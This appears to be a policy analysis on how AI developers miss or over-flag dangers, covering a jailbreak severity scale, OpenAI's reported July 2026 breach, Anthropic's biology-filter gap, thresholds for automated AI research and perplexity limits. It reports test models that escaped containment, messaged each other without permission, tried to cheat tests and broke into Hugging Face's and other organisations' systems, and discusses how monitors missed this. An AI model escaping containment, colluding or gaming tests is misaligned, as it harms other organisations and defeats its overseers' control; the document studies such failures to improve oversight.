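In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards (US Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns but warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension, although other news may have contributed. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable capability, and how a company could appeal.

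### A severity scale for jailbreaks

To answer part of that question, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale uses four scores to rate each cyber jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
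| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available models can do the same | It greatly speeds up expert attackers |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | One flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | One or two attempts |
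| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work or remains secret | It is already public |

A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets an overall rating of 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would rate 0 because every scanner can already detect the flaw. If Anthropic's tests of other models were right, the Amazon finding would also rate 0.

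With an agreed scale, the government and Anthropic would at least have been arguing about something they could test. They could have given the same task to Fable and several other models and compared the results, possibly within a day. The scale also leans towards caution in that reviewers can raise the calculated rating, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix, but can't lower it.

The rating still depends on who chooses the models for comparison. A company that wants a low rating can pick the strongest rival model and count anything that model can do as already possible with existing tools. If every developer does this, each can use the others' weak safeguards to excuse its own. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models raised the same problem. An independent body such as CAISI could choose the comparison models and run the tests.

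The draft also doesn't specify how sure anyone must be before assigning a score. If a tester thinks there is a 90% chance that a jailbreak adds nothing and a 10% chance that it greatly helps expert attackers, the most likely rating is 0. But a 10% chance of a critical jailbreak may be more than enough to justify temporary restrictions. Testers should therefore report the probability of each rating, and the government should decide in advance what probability of a high rating justifies monitoring, new filters or suspension. So far Anthropic has promised a specific response only to the most severe jailbreaks, for which it will begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity.

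## Missed dangers disclosed in 2026 and what they cost

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed a danger it had overlooked. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and Anthropic had left its biological weapons filters off for tens of thousands of contractors. It is unclear whether either company had classified a dangerous model as safe, so these failures may not be false negatives, although they resemble them.

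### The July breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards. Without being told to, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI had believed the environment was secure. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the barriers. The company had also seen several signs of trouble.

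| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | A model in training first tries to communicate with others without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opens an incident and starts repairs; testing later resumes |
| 11 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
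| 19 July | A security alert starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion |

About eight weeks after the team's observation, OpenAI discovered what its models had done. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

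OpenAI knew its models were good at hacking and ran these tests to find out how good. But it had not anticipated what the models could do together. They were supposed to work separately, and OpenAI thinks sharing their discoveries made them far more capable than any one of them alone. A test that scores one model at a time would miss this. Some of the models also kept working for days, an ability OpenAI had admitted in February that it could not robustly test. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a tier for the internal model, so outsiders can't tell whether it had wrongly placed the model below Critical.

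The models' inclination seems to have mattered more than their ability. They were trying to cheat on the test, and they rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That change presumably didn't affect the model's underlying ability, so a capability tier would not have predicted the difference. OpenAI's models in July were both dangerous and misaligned (acting against their developer's intentions), but *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can be either one without the other.

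OpenAI also failed to run automated monitors on these tests, though it used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the breach.

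The term "false negative" fits OpenAI's belief that the test environment was secure and its decision to resume testing in July. It would fit the model's classification only if OpenAI had rated the model below a tier it had reached, and there is no public evidence of that.

### Eleven months without biology filters

Anthropic's failure was almost entirely a gap in coverage. From May 2025, when it first released a model under ASL-3, until April 2026, its biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed the gap. According to The Next Web, the report's totals were roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, or about 400,000 exchanges a day.

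Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many vendors could not have screened out even someone seeking help with a known weapon. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have been hired, for example for red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers from a model.

In February 2026, nine months into the gap, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. It didn't know that the filters were off for these users. In August it changed the rating to low but not negligible and revised the February rating to low.

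Anthropic designated the models, possibly on too little evidence, and then failed to apply one of the safeguards to some users. For those users, the effect was the same as if it had never designated the models, but Anthropic had not missed a dangerous capability. "False negative" fits the February risk rating better, because Anthropic now considers that rating too low.

When Anthropic found the 11-month security gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the affected conversations for harmful biology. The French technology site Clubic reports in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found a few conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly worrying misuse.

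This is reassuring, but a malicious contractor would have been hardest to spot in the red-teaming transcripts, because contractors were hired to ask for dangerous answers there. If the 30 were a random sample of the 378 from outside the company, finding nothing worrying in them is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with as many as 34 worrying transcripts among the 378. Sonnet 5 may also have failed to flag some dangerous conversations.

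### Counting the costs

The breach damaged other companies. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal systems. Hugging Face also had to investigate, and hosted models refused to help, which made the work harder. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its products or customer data.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report on the breach ran to 37 pages, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, wrote 91 more about just seven days of events. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike, isolated the internal model's weights and moved staff to security and safety work. It stopped the tests that were still running, then paused training for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer.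 The breach probably also contributed to Astra's delay, along with OpenAI's worries about Astra's abilities.

Anthropic faced some of the consequences. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. The office of US Representative Casar then asked whether Anthropic could be sure there were no other cases and what period the 141,006 test runs in its review covered. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, citing recent security incidents. In his newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that even "very low" would have been misleading and leans towards medium. He also points out that Anthropic had cited its monitoring as a reason for confidence, although it hadn't noticed the three break-ins until it went looking for them.

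The filter gap has no known victims, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have paused training or delayed a release because of it. Its visible consequences are the review and the worse risk rating. But the gap also exposed people to a chance of serious harm, and that risk counts as a consequence even if the harm never happened.

Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If the filter gap added a one-in-100,000 chance of such an event, its expected cost was hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody has measured the increase, and it could be far smaller. But it isn't zero, because some users try to hide worrying biological research from Anthropic, as Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported in September.

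The review found nobody who got serious help with a weapon, so Anthropic should now expect less harm from the gap. If the review had an 80% chance of catching any such person, this result cuts the expected harm to about a fifth of the earlier estimate. But a company deciding how much to spend on preventing the next gap should use the full estimate, because it can't know in advance whether anyone will exploit that gap.

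### Why late detection costs more

The longer a gap lasts, the more people it exposes and the more capable the models become. Suppose a gap causes an expected loss of 1 unit a month at first, and the monthly loss doubles every four months as new models replace old ones. Over 11 months, the total is about 33 units. If the company finds the gap halfway through, the total is about 9, so halving the delay prevents almost three-quarters of the loss.

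Delay can also give training time to reinforce bad behaviour. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the test systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI might have fixed the problem in May by repairing the training environment, but by late July the finished model had learned the behaviour and OpenAI had to quarantine it.

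Evidence also disappears. The July repairs at OpenAI accidentally erased the models' messages before the people in charge understood what the messages were. Anthropic's setting had prevented the classifiers from recording anything, so the company had to search the raw transcripts. Other decisions also come to depend on the mistake, as Anthropic's February rating did. If a developer has published a model's weights before finding the mistake, it can't recall them.

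Finding one gap is also evidence of others. Anthropic drew this conclusion itself, partly because of another incident in April 2026. Contractors at a data-labelling firm had used a flaw to get access for weeks, including two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic learned of it only from an outside report.

### A model of detection delay

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how gaps in testing delay the discovery of a dangerous ability. It places danger on a single scale and orders tests by the level each can detect. The developer's estimate of a model's danger is the highest level any test has found. Tests aimed above the model's true level never detect anything, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

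Let y be the model's true level of danger. At each level u, the tests have a sensitivity r(u), which is high where the developer has many good tests and zero where it has none. The estimate is no higher than a level x only if every test between x and y fails to detect the ability. The probability of this is

P(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), where the integral runs from x to y

If x is a capability threshold, this is the chance that the developer has not noticed a model crossing it. At the moment of crossing, y equals x and the integral is zero, so the developer cannot have noticed yet. The chance that the developer has noticed grows as the model moves past the threshold, but slowly if the tests at those levels are poor.

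Bova and colleagues define the bias as the average estimate minus the true level. If the sensitivity is k at every level, the bias is about −1/k, so making the tests four times as sensitive cuts the bias to about a quarter.

In this example, the unit of danger is one doubling of ability, which we assume takes four months. The table compares weak tests (k = 1), good tests (k = 4), and good tests with a gap covering the first doubling above the threshold.

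| Tests | Average understatement four months after crossing | Chance of having noticed by then | Time until a 90% chance of having noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 doubling | 63% | 9.2 months |
| Good | 0.25 doublings | 98% | 2.3 months |
| Good, with a gap | 1.25 doublings | 0% | 6.3 months |

Four months after a model crosses the threshold, a developer with good tests but a gap in the wrong place is worse off than one with weak tests throughout. Its good results for everything below the threshold could also make it overconfident. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests near the current level of ability, which track steady progress, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit the delay in detection if ability jumps.

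The model leaves out over-designation because it assumes that no test overstates an AI system's ability. It can therefore show how late a developer will notice a danger, but not how many false alarms the developer should accept to notice it sooner. It also puts every danger on one scale, which is a large simplification because an AI system can improve quickly at hacking and slowly at biology.

It also treats a danger as detected once a test has found it. In May, an OpenAI team had evidence of the problem, but other people never heard about it, and more sensitive tests would not have helped them. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that good estimates are useless if nobody acts on them, and give competition between developers as one reason that might happen. OpenAI blames its delay on weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to warnings. It has since written clearer rules about who must respond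 and who can stop a run.

### How quickly a test result goes out of date

Even an accurate test result soon becomes too low if developers keep applying it to newer models. If ability doubles every four months, a six-month-old result understates it by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. This rate is realistic for hacking, since CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by AISI that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. The result for a single model goes out of date more slowly, because only better tools and methods can make that model more useful to an attacker.

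Suppose a developer's best model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 10 hours, and the threshold is 20 hours. Six months later, its newest model can complete tasks of about 28 hours. Its models crossed the threshold after four months, so if the developer still relies on the old result, it has missed the crossing for two months.

The developer could add a buffer and act before a model reaches the threshold. To be sure that no model passes 20 hours between tests, it would have to act at about 7 hours if it tests every six months, but could wait until 14 if it tests every two months. A larger buffer means more false positives, so testing more often lets a developer reduce both kinds of error. If ability doubled only every eight months, a six-month-old result would be too low by a factor of about 1.7, and a buffer set for the faster rate would be stricter than necessary.

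Company-wide risk reports have the same problem. Anthropic's report, published on 14 August, covered only the period up to 15 July. Clubic reports that Anthropic has promised a new one every three to six months. If the next report appears after six months, readers will be relying on information seven months old, and at this rate of progress, capability estimates that old would be too low by a factor of about 3.4. Anthropic also publishes test results when it releases a new model, which helps, but they don't cover models it uses only internally.

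### Is better containment the answer?

Neither failure clearly supports designating models on weaker evidence. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security advisory firm IANS treated the breach as a failure of monitoring and governance. CSIS recommends repeated evaluation, controls on network access and better containment for tests, and warns against restricting cyber-capable models so much that defenders can't use them.

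This objection is right about the filter gap. Anthropic had already designated its models because it couldn't rule out the danger, and lowering the bar further would not have turned the filters on. More designations could make such gaps more common, since each adds safeguards that someone has to check. Anthropic needed to test routinely whether each of its platforms blocked dangerous questions, which would have taken few resources.

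The objection is mostly right about the breach too, but a developer can't decide how securely to contain a model without some idea of what the model can do. Anthropic said, in a statement quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, that companies test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do. So a developer has to choose the containment before seeing the test results, and should assume that the model may be considerably more capable than the last one. This means acting on weak evidence, but isolating and monitoring a model during tests takes less evidence to justify than a long release delay or a broad public filter, because it is much less of a burden.

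Some safeguards would also make the tests worse. ChatGPT's usual instructions and software greatly reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, but a developer that always tested with them might miss dangerous capabilities that an attacker could draw out without them. Strong barriers around the test and monitoring that doesn't intervene avoid this problem, as long as the model has everything it needs to show its full ability.

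OpenAI's monitoring rule for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol would have covered the July tests if OpenAI had rated the internal model correctly. But the rule depends on that rating, so a developer that underestimates a new model could leave it unmonitored. Thresholds for what a model can do on its own, including AI research, have the same problem.

Containment also goes out of date. OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in a test environment that the company had already validated. OpenAI is now using its models to automate attacks on its own barriers. If it uses an older model for this, the barriers may pass the test but fail against the next model.

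## Thresholds for automated AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes both documents and points out that both can be true, because the declaration is about where Anthropic expects its research to go, while the earlier judgment is about a single model.

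A company whose models do much of its research could advance so quickly that its models gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking before it has tested for those abilities or prepared safeguards.

### What the thresholds measure and trigger

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added a working test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

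OpenAI's High tier for self-improvement, which is equivalent to giving every researcher a good engineer's help, is lower than Anthropic's threshold, and its Critical tier is much higher. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A company whose AI had doubled its pace of research would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but still be far from OpenAI's Critical tier.

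The consequences of crossing the thresholds also differ. OpenAI has to pause development at Critical, while Anthropic has to pursue security projects, fuller logs and outside review. Anthropic also plans to use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It plans to examine its models for dangerous tendencies and to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty combined. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and none of them requires it to stop development.

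### Who notices a designation

When a developer designates a model as dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, it adds filters, and users complain about them within days. A designation for AI research mostly changes how the developer itself works. Engineers need more approvals to access the model weights, agents wait for monitors to check their actions, and money that could have gone to research goes to security staff.

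In June, Anthropic briefly made Fable 5 less helpful with AI development without telling users. According to Help Net Security, while training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also limited how much they improved at some research skills, such as designing better language models. Both models are about as good at these skills as Opus 5.5, and Anthropic says that related skills such as agentic coding did not suffer. Customers who train their own models miss out on an improvement, but few others would notice.

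The greatest harm to a company that halts or slows its research is probably that it falls behind its rivals. Suppose the company is making progress at twice its historical pace. A three-month halt then loses it six months of progress at the old pace, and safeguards that slow its research by 10% lose it about 2.4 months of such progress a year. A rival that accepts neither delay gains by the same amount, and the gap may widen because the rival also gets better automated researchers sooner.

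### From test scores to staff surveys

As with biological weapons, Anthropic had to show that each model was far enough below the threshold. Benchmarks could support that case only while models did badly on them. According to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), Anthropic said it knew when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that later models would be close to the threshold. It therefore promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its future frontier models.

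A post in the forum thread *wunan's shortform* describes an Anthropic system card in which all the tests of AI research were close to saturation, meaning that models scored near the maximum. A saturated test provides little evidence about whether a model is above the threshold. For example, if 95% of models above the threshold and 80% of models below it pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is above it from 10% to only 11.7%.

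In its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, Anthropic turned to a staff survey to support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence of this because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, METR had problems with the framing, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

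A small survey can't rule out much, even if everyone answers carefully. If a company asks 15 employees whether a model could replace a researcher and all of them say no, up to 18% of the staff might still think it could (at 95% confidence). The employees could also all be wrong, since they are judging what the model might do with tools and methods that nobody has built yet.

METR's more basic objection was that the argument overlooked what could happen before full automation. AI might make all researchers much faster before it can replace any of them.

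Surveys about speed have the opposite problem. In informal polls in October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because one person's productivity gain doesn't give the company an equal gain. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole job goes only 1.85 times as fast.

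### Measuring a twofold acceleration

A company can avoid some of these problems by measuring how quickly its models improve. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, so that harder tests can still track progress after easier ones saturate. It then compares the slope of the scores before and after a given date.

| Date in 2026 | Finding |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report: research is significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast |
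| September | Opus 5.5 system card: a speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| Autumn | Haiku 5.5 system card: 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR's assessment: 1.9 times |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card: this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Amended share prospectus: Anthropic has met the threshold |

METR spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to internal scores, surveys and about 15 interviews. It compared progress since October 2025 with progress before then and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the Haiku 5.5 figure was lower because it left out newer models that Anthropic had not released. Someone who could see only the public models might have concluded that progress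 had hardly accelerated, and missed that the threshold had been crossed.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI for research, but it was very unsure. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may improve faster than the rest of research, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's own overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times.

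If METR's interval is read as a range of probabilities, there is roughly a 40% chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, meaning that the pace had more than doubled. If only the part of the speedup due to AI counts, the total pace would have to exceed 2.25 times the baseline, and the chance falls to roughly 20%. February's test also used progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, while METR's baseline started in March 2024. On all of these readings, a developer that required a probability above 50% would have declared the capability absent, while one that considered a miss nine times as bad as an over-designation would have had a threshold of 10% and declared it present.

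Independent observers leaned towards judging the capability present. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already. It notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasts that were too low are a reason to give less weight to the expectation that the next model will fall short of the threshold.

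### A rewritten threshold

Anthropic changed the wording of its thresholds during this period. According to The Next Web, the company had rewritten two by the time of the August report, including the one for novel weapons. For AI research, February's general description covered both full automation and dramatic acceleration, but the working test specified only acceleration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives a test for each: replacing all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress.

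Some change was justified because saturated benchmarks no longer showed gains, and the February policy had itself suggested that thresholds that were easier to measure might be useful. But replacing all staff "at competitive cost" is a demanding condition. A company could have AI that does everything its researchers do but costs twice as much, and it would not meet that part of the threshold. The other part, doubling the pace of research, matters more for now because AI is likely to do that well before it replaces all staff.

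A doubled pace is also a lagging indicator. The company needs months of scores to distinguish a steeper slope from one or two models that scored well by chance, and it is already past the threshold during those months. METR had asked Anthropic in May for evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic took almost four months to say so, and in that time made progress that would have taken about eight months at the old pace. By the time of its review, METR had seen scores from later models, which Anthropic's staff could not have used in the August report.

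The November decision avoided some of this delay. Anthropic wrote that it made the determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had similarly put Opus 4 under ASL-3 before it knew whether the safeguards were necessary. Acting on a forecast gives the company time to prepare, but a forecast about unreleased models is very hard for outsiders to check.

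### The end of the pledge to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0 dropped this promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons.

Anthropic found itself in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models did well enough on quick biology tests that it could not argue the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Larger studies took so long that more capable models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic took precautions itself, but it could hardly persuade competitors and governments to act on evidence that had not convinced its own staff.

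Anthropic also thought that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

The argument about ambiguity is the least convincing of the three. Uncertainty weakens the case for asking others to act, but the old rule was meant for uncertain situations. In its own review, Anthropic credits the old policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, which gives some support to acting alone. However, rivals might be less willing to copy a pause than a policy document.

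The argument about what one company can achieve is stronger. If a safeguard doesn't exist, promising to wait for it means promising to stop indefinitely while competitors carry on. But Anthropic could have kept the pledge for safeguards it was able to achieve and made an exception for the rest.

What remains is a promise to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
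- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers the most worrying situation, a close race in which a developer has weak safeguards. Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence of a safe lead while OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Under the new policy, Anthropic has no duty to wait if it is in doubt about competitors, whereas in 2025 doubt about a model meant more safeguards.

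### The developer as judge

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision about each risk report and what follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies have to approve the report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks others already create.

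This leaves the decision to people responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. A false positive would take up Anthropic's time and money, while a false negative would mostly harm outsiders. These incentives can matter even if the company is honest. With a 1.9-fold estimate, an uncertain baseline and an unclear share due to AI, a reasonable employee could defend either answer, and would find it easier to accept the one that costs the company less.

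Anthropic's case is more complicated because it made the announcement in a prospectus. Investors may like to hear that a company's AI has doubled the speed of its research, so a designation could be good advertising, but overstating the speedup could bring legal trouble. These pressures don't reliably cancel out, and a company with no share sale ahead would face only the drawbacks of a designation.

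Dropping the pledge to pause may have made it easier for Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed. The old policy could have then obliged it to stop until it had safeguards it considered nearly impossible to achieve, which gave it a strong incentive to conclude that it had not reached the threshold. The new policy lets it acknowledge the crossing and keep working. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company was holding back one internal model but not slowing development broadly. Only if someone acts on it may an accurate label with mild consequences be better than a severe rule that nobody ever finds applicable.

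### Evaluators inside the company

One remedy is to let outsiders see the same evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as still off limits. The exclusion of model architecture matters here because improving it is one way AI could speed up its own development.

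Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as SecureBio, need permission to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

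In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the comparison with bank examiners to criticize Anthropic. Banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice, and he thinks six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Bank examiners also have a regulator's authority, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

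METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is less independent. Anthropic pays it directly and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

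The November assessment was a separate project that began before the embedding. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster.

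It is hard for the public to check whether a company has automated its AI research, because the best evidence is often a description of how to do it. This is also the evidence a company most wants to keep from competitors for commercial reasons. A government body with legal powers and a duty of secrecy could read the full version. Until one does, the public has to rely on METR's word, which is much better than relying on Anthropic's alone.

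### Perplexity as a shared limit

Evaluators can make a designation more honest, but they can't reduce the competitive disadvantage that comes with it. That disadvantage would be much smaller if every developer stopped at the same point. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring that point with perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that he wants developers to use perplexity and other measurements to set shared limits, which none will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

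A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next, averaged over a long text. A lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI published its own log-perplexity figures, measured on internal code that it had kept out of training. The middle column below converts them to the typical (geometric mean) probability, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

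| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right continuation | What OpenAI links with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, expected but not yet seen |

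Perplexity is easy to compute and, unlike a benchmark, doesn't saturate once models pass a fixed set of tasks. Pachocki admitted that the measure has several weaknesses. Developers use different training data and test sets, so their figures aren't comparable. Perplexity doesn't translate directly into what a model can do, and nobody knows its lowest possible value. Letting a model reason in writing before it answers makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a model could stay within the limit and still be dangerous.

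*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and gives each answer a probability of 80%. Its log-perplexity is 0.50. Another model is right 85% of the time but gives each answer a probability of 99%. Its log-perplexity is 0.70 because the measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the more accurate model looks weaker. A developer close to the limit could exploit this by making its model overconfident on the test.

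An independent body could run every developer's model on one secret set of texts. Developers would then no longer be using different test sets, though their training data would still differ. The limit would also need to be combined with direct tests of dangerous abilities, which Pachocki's reference to other measurements seems to allow.

A common limit would affect developers differently. If lower values meant greater capability and the limit were 0.72, a leader at 0.74 would have to stop almost at once, while a rival at 0.80 could keep improving until it caught up. The leader would lose its advantage but would not fall behind, provided that every serious competitor joined. No other developer had agreed to do so when OpenAI published the proposal.

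## False alarms, alarm fatigue and inflated tiers

When a danger is rare, even a good test can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of cases are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 cases, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are true. For the same test, the share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common the danger is.

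| Share of cases that are dangerous | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

A designer who wants a larger share of alarms to be correct should usually start by reducing false alarms. If 1% of cases are dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of safe cases, 15% of its alarms are correct. Flagging only 1% of safe cases raises that share to 48%, while catching every dangerous case raises it only to 17%.

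With the 1% bar from the earlier examples, an alarm with a 15% chance of being true is still worth acting on, but this assumes people keep responding to alarms. If they ignore half of them, a system that detects 90% of dangers protects them from only 45%. Nobody seems to have measured whether early AI warnings, such as the one about GPT-2, weakened the response to later ones, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

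### Do people stop responding?

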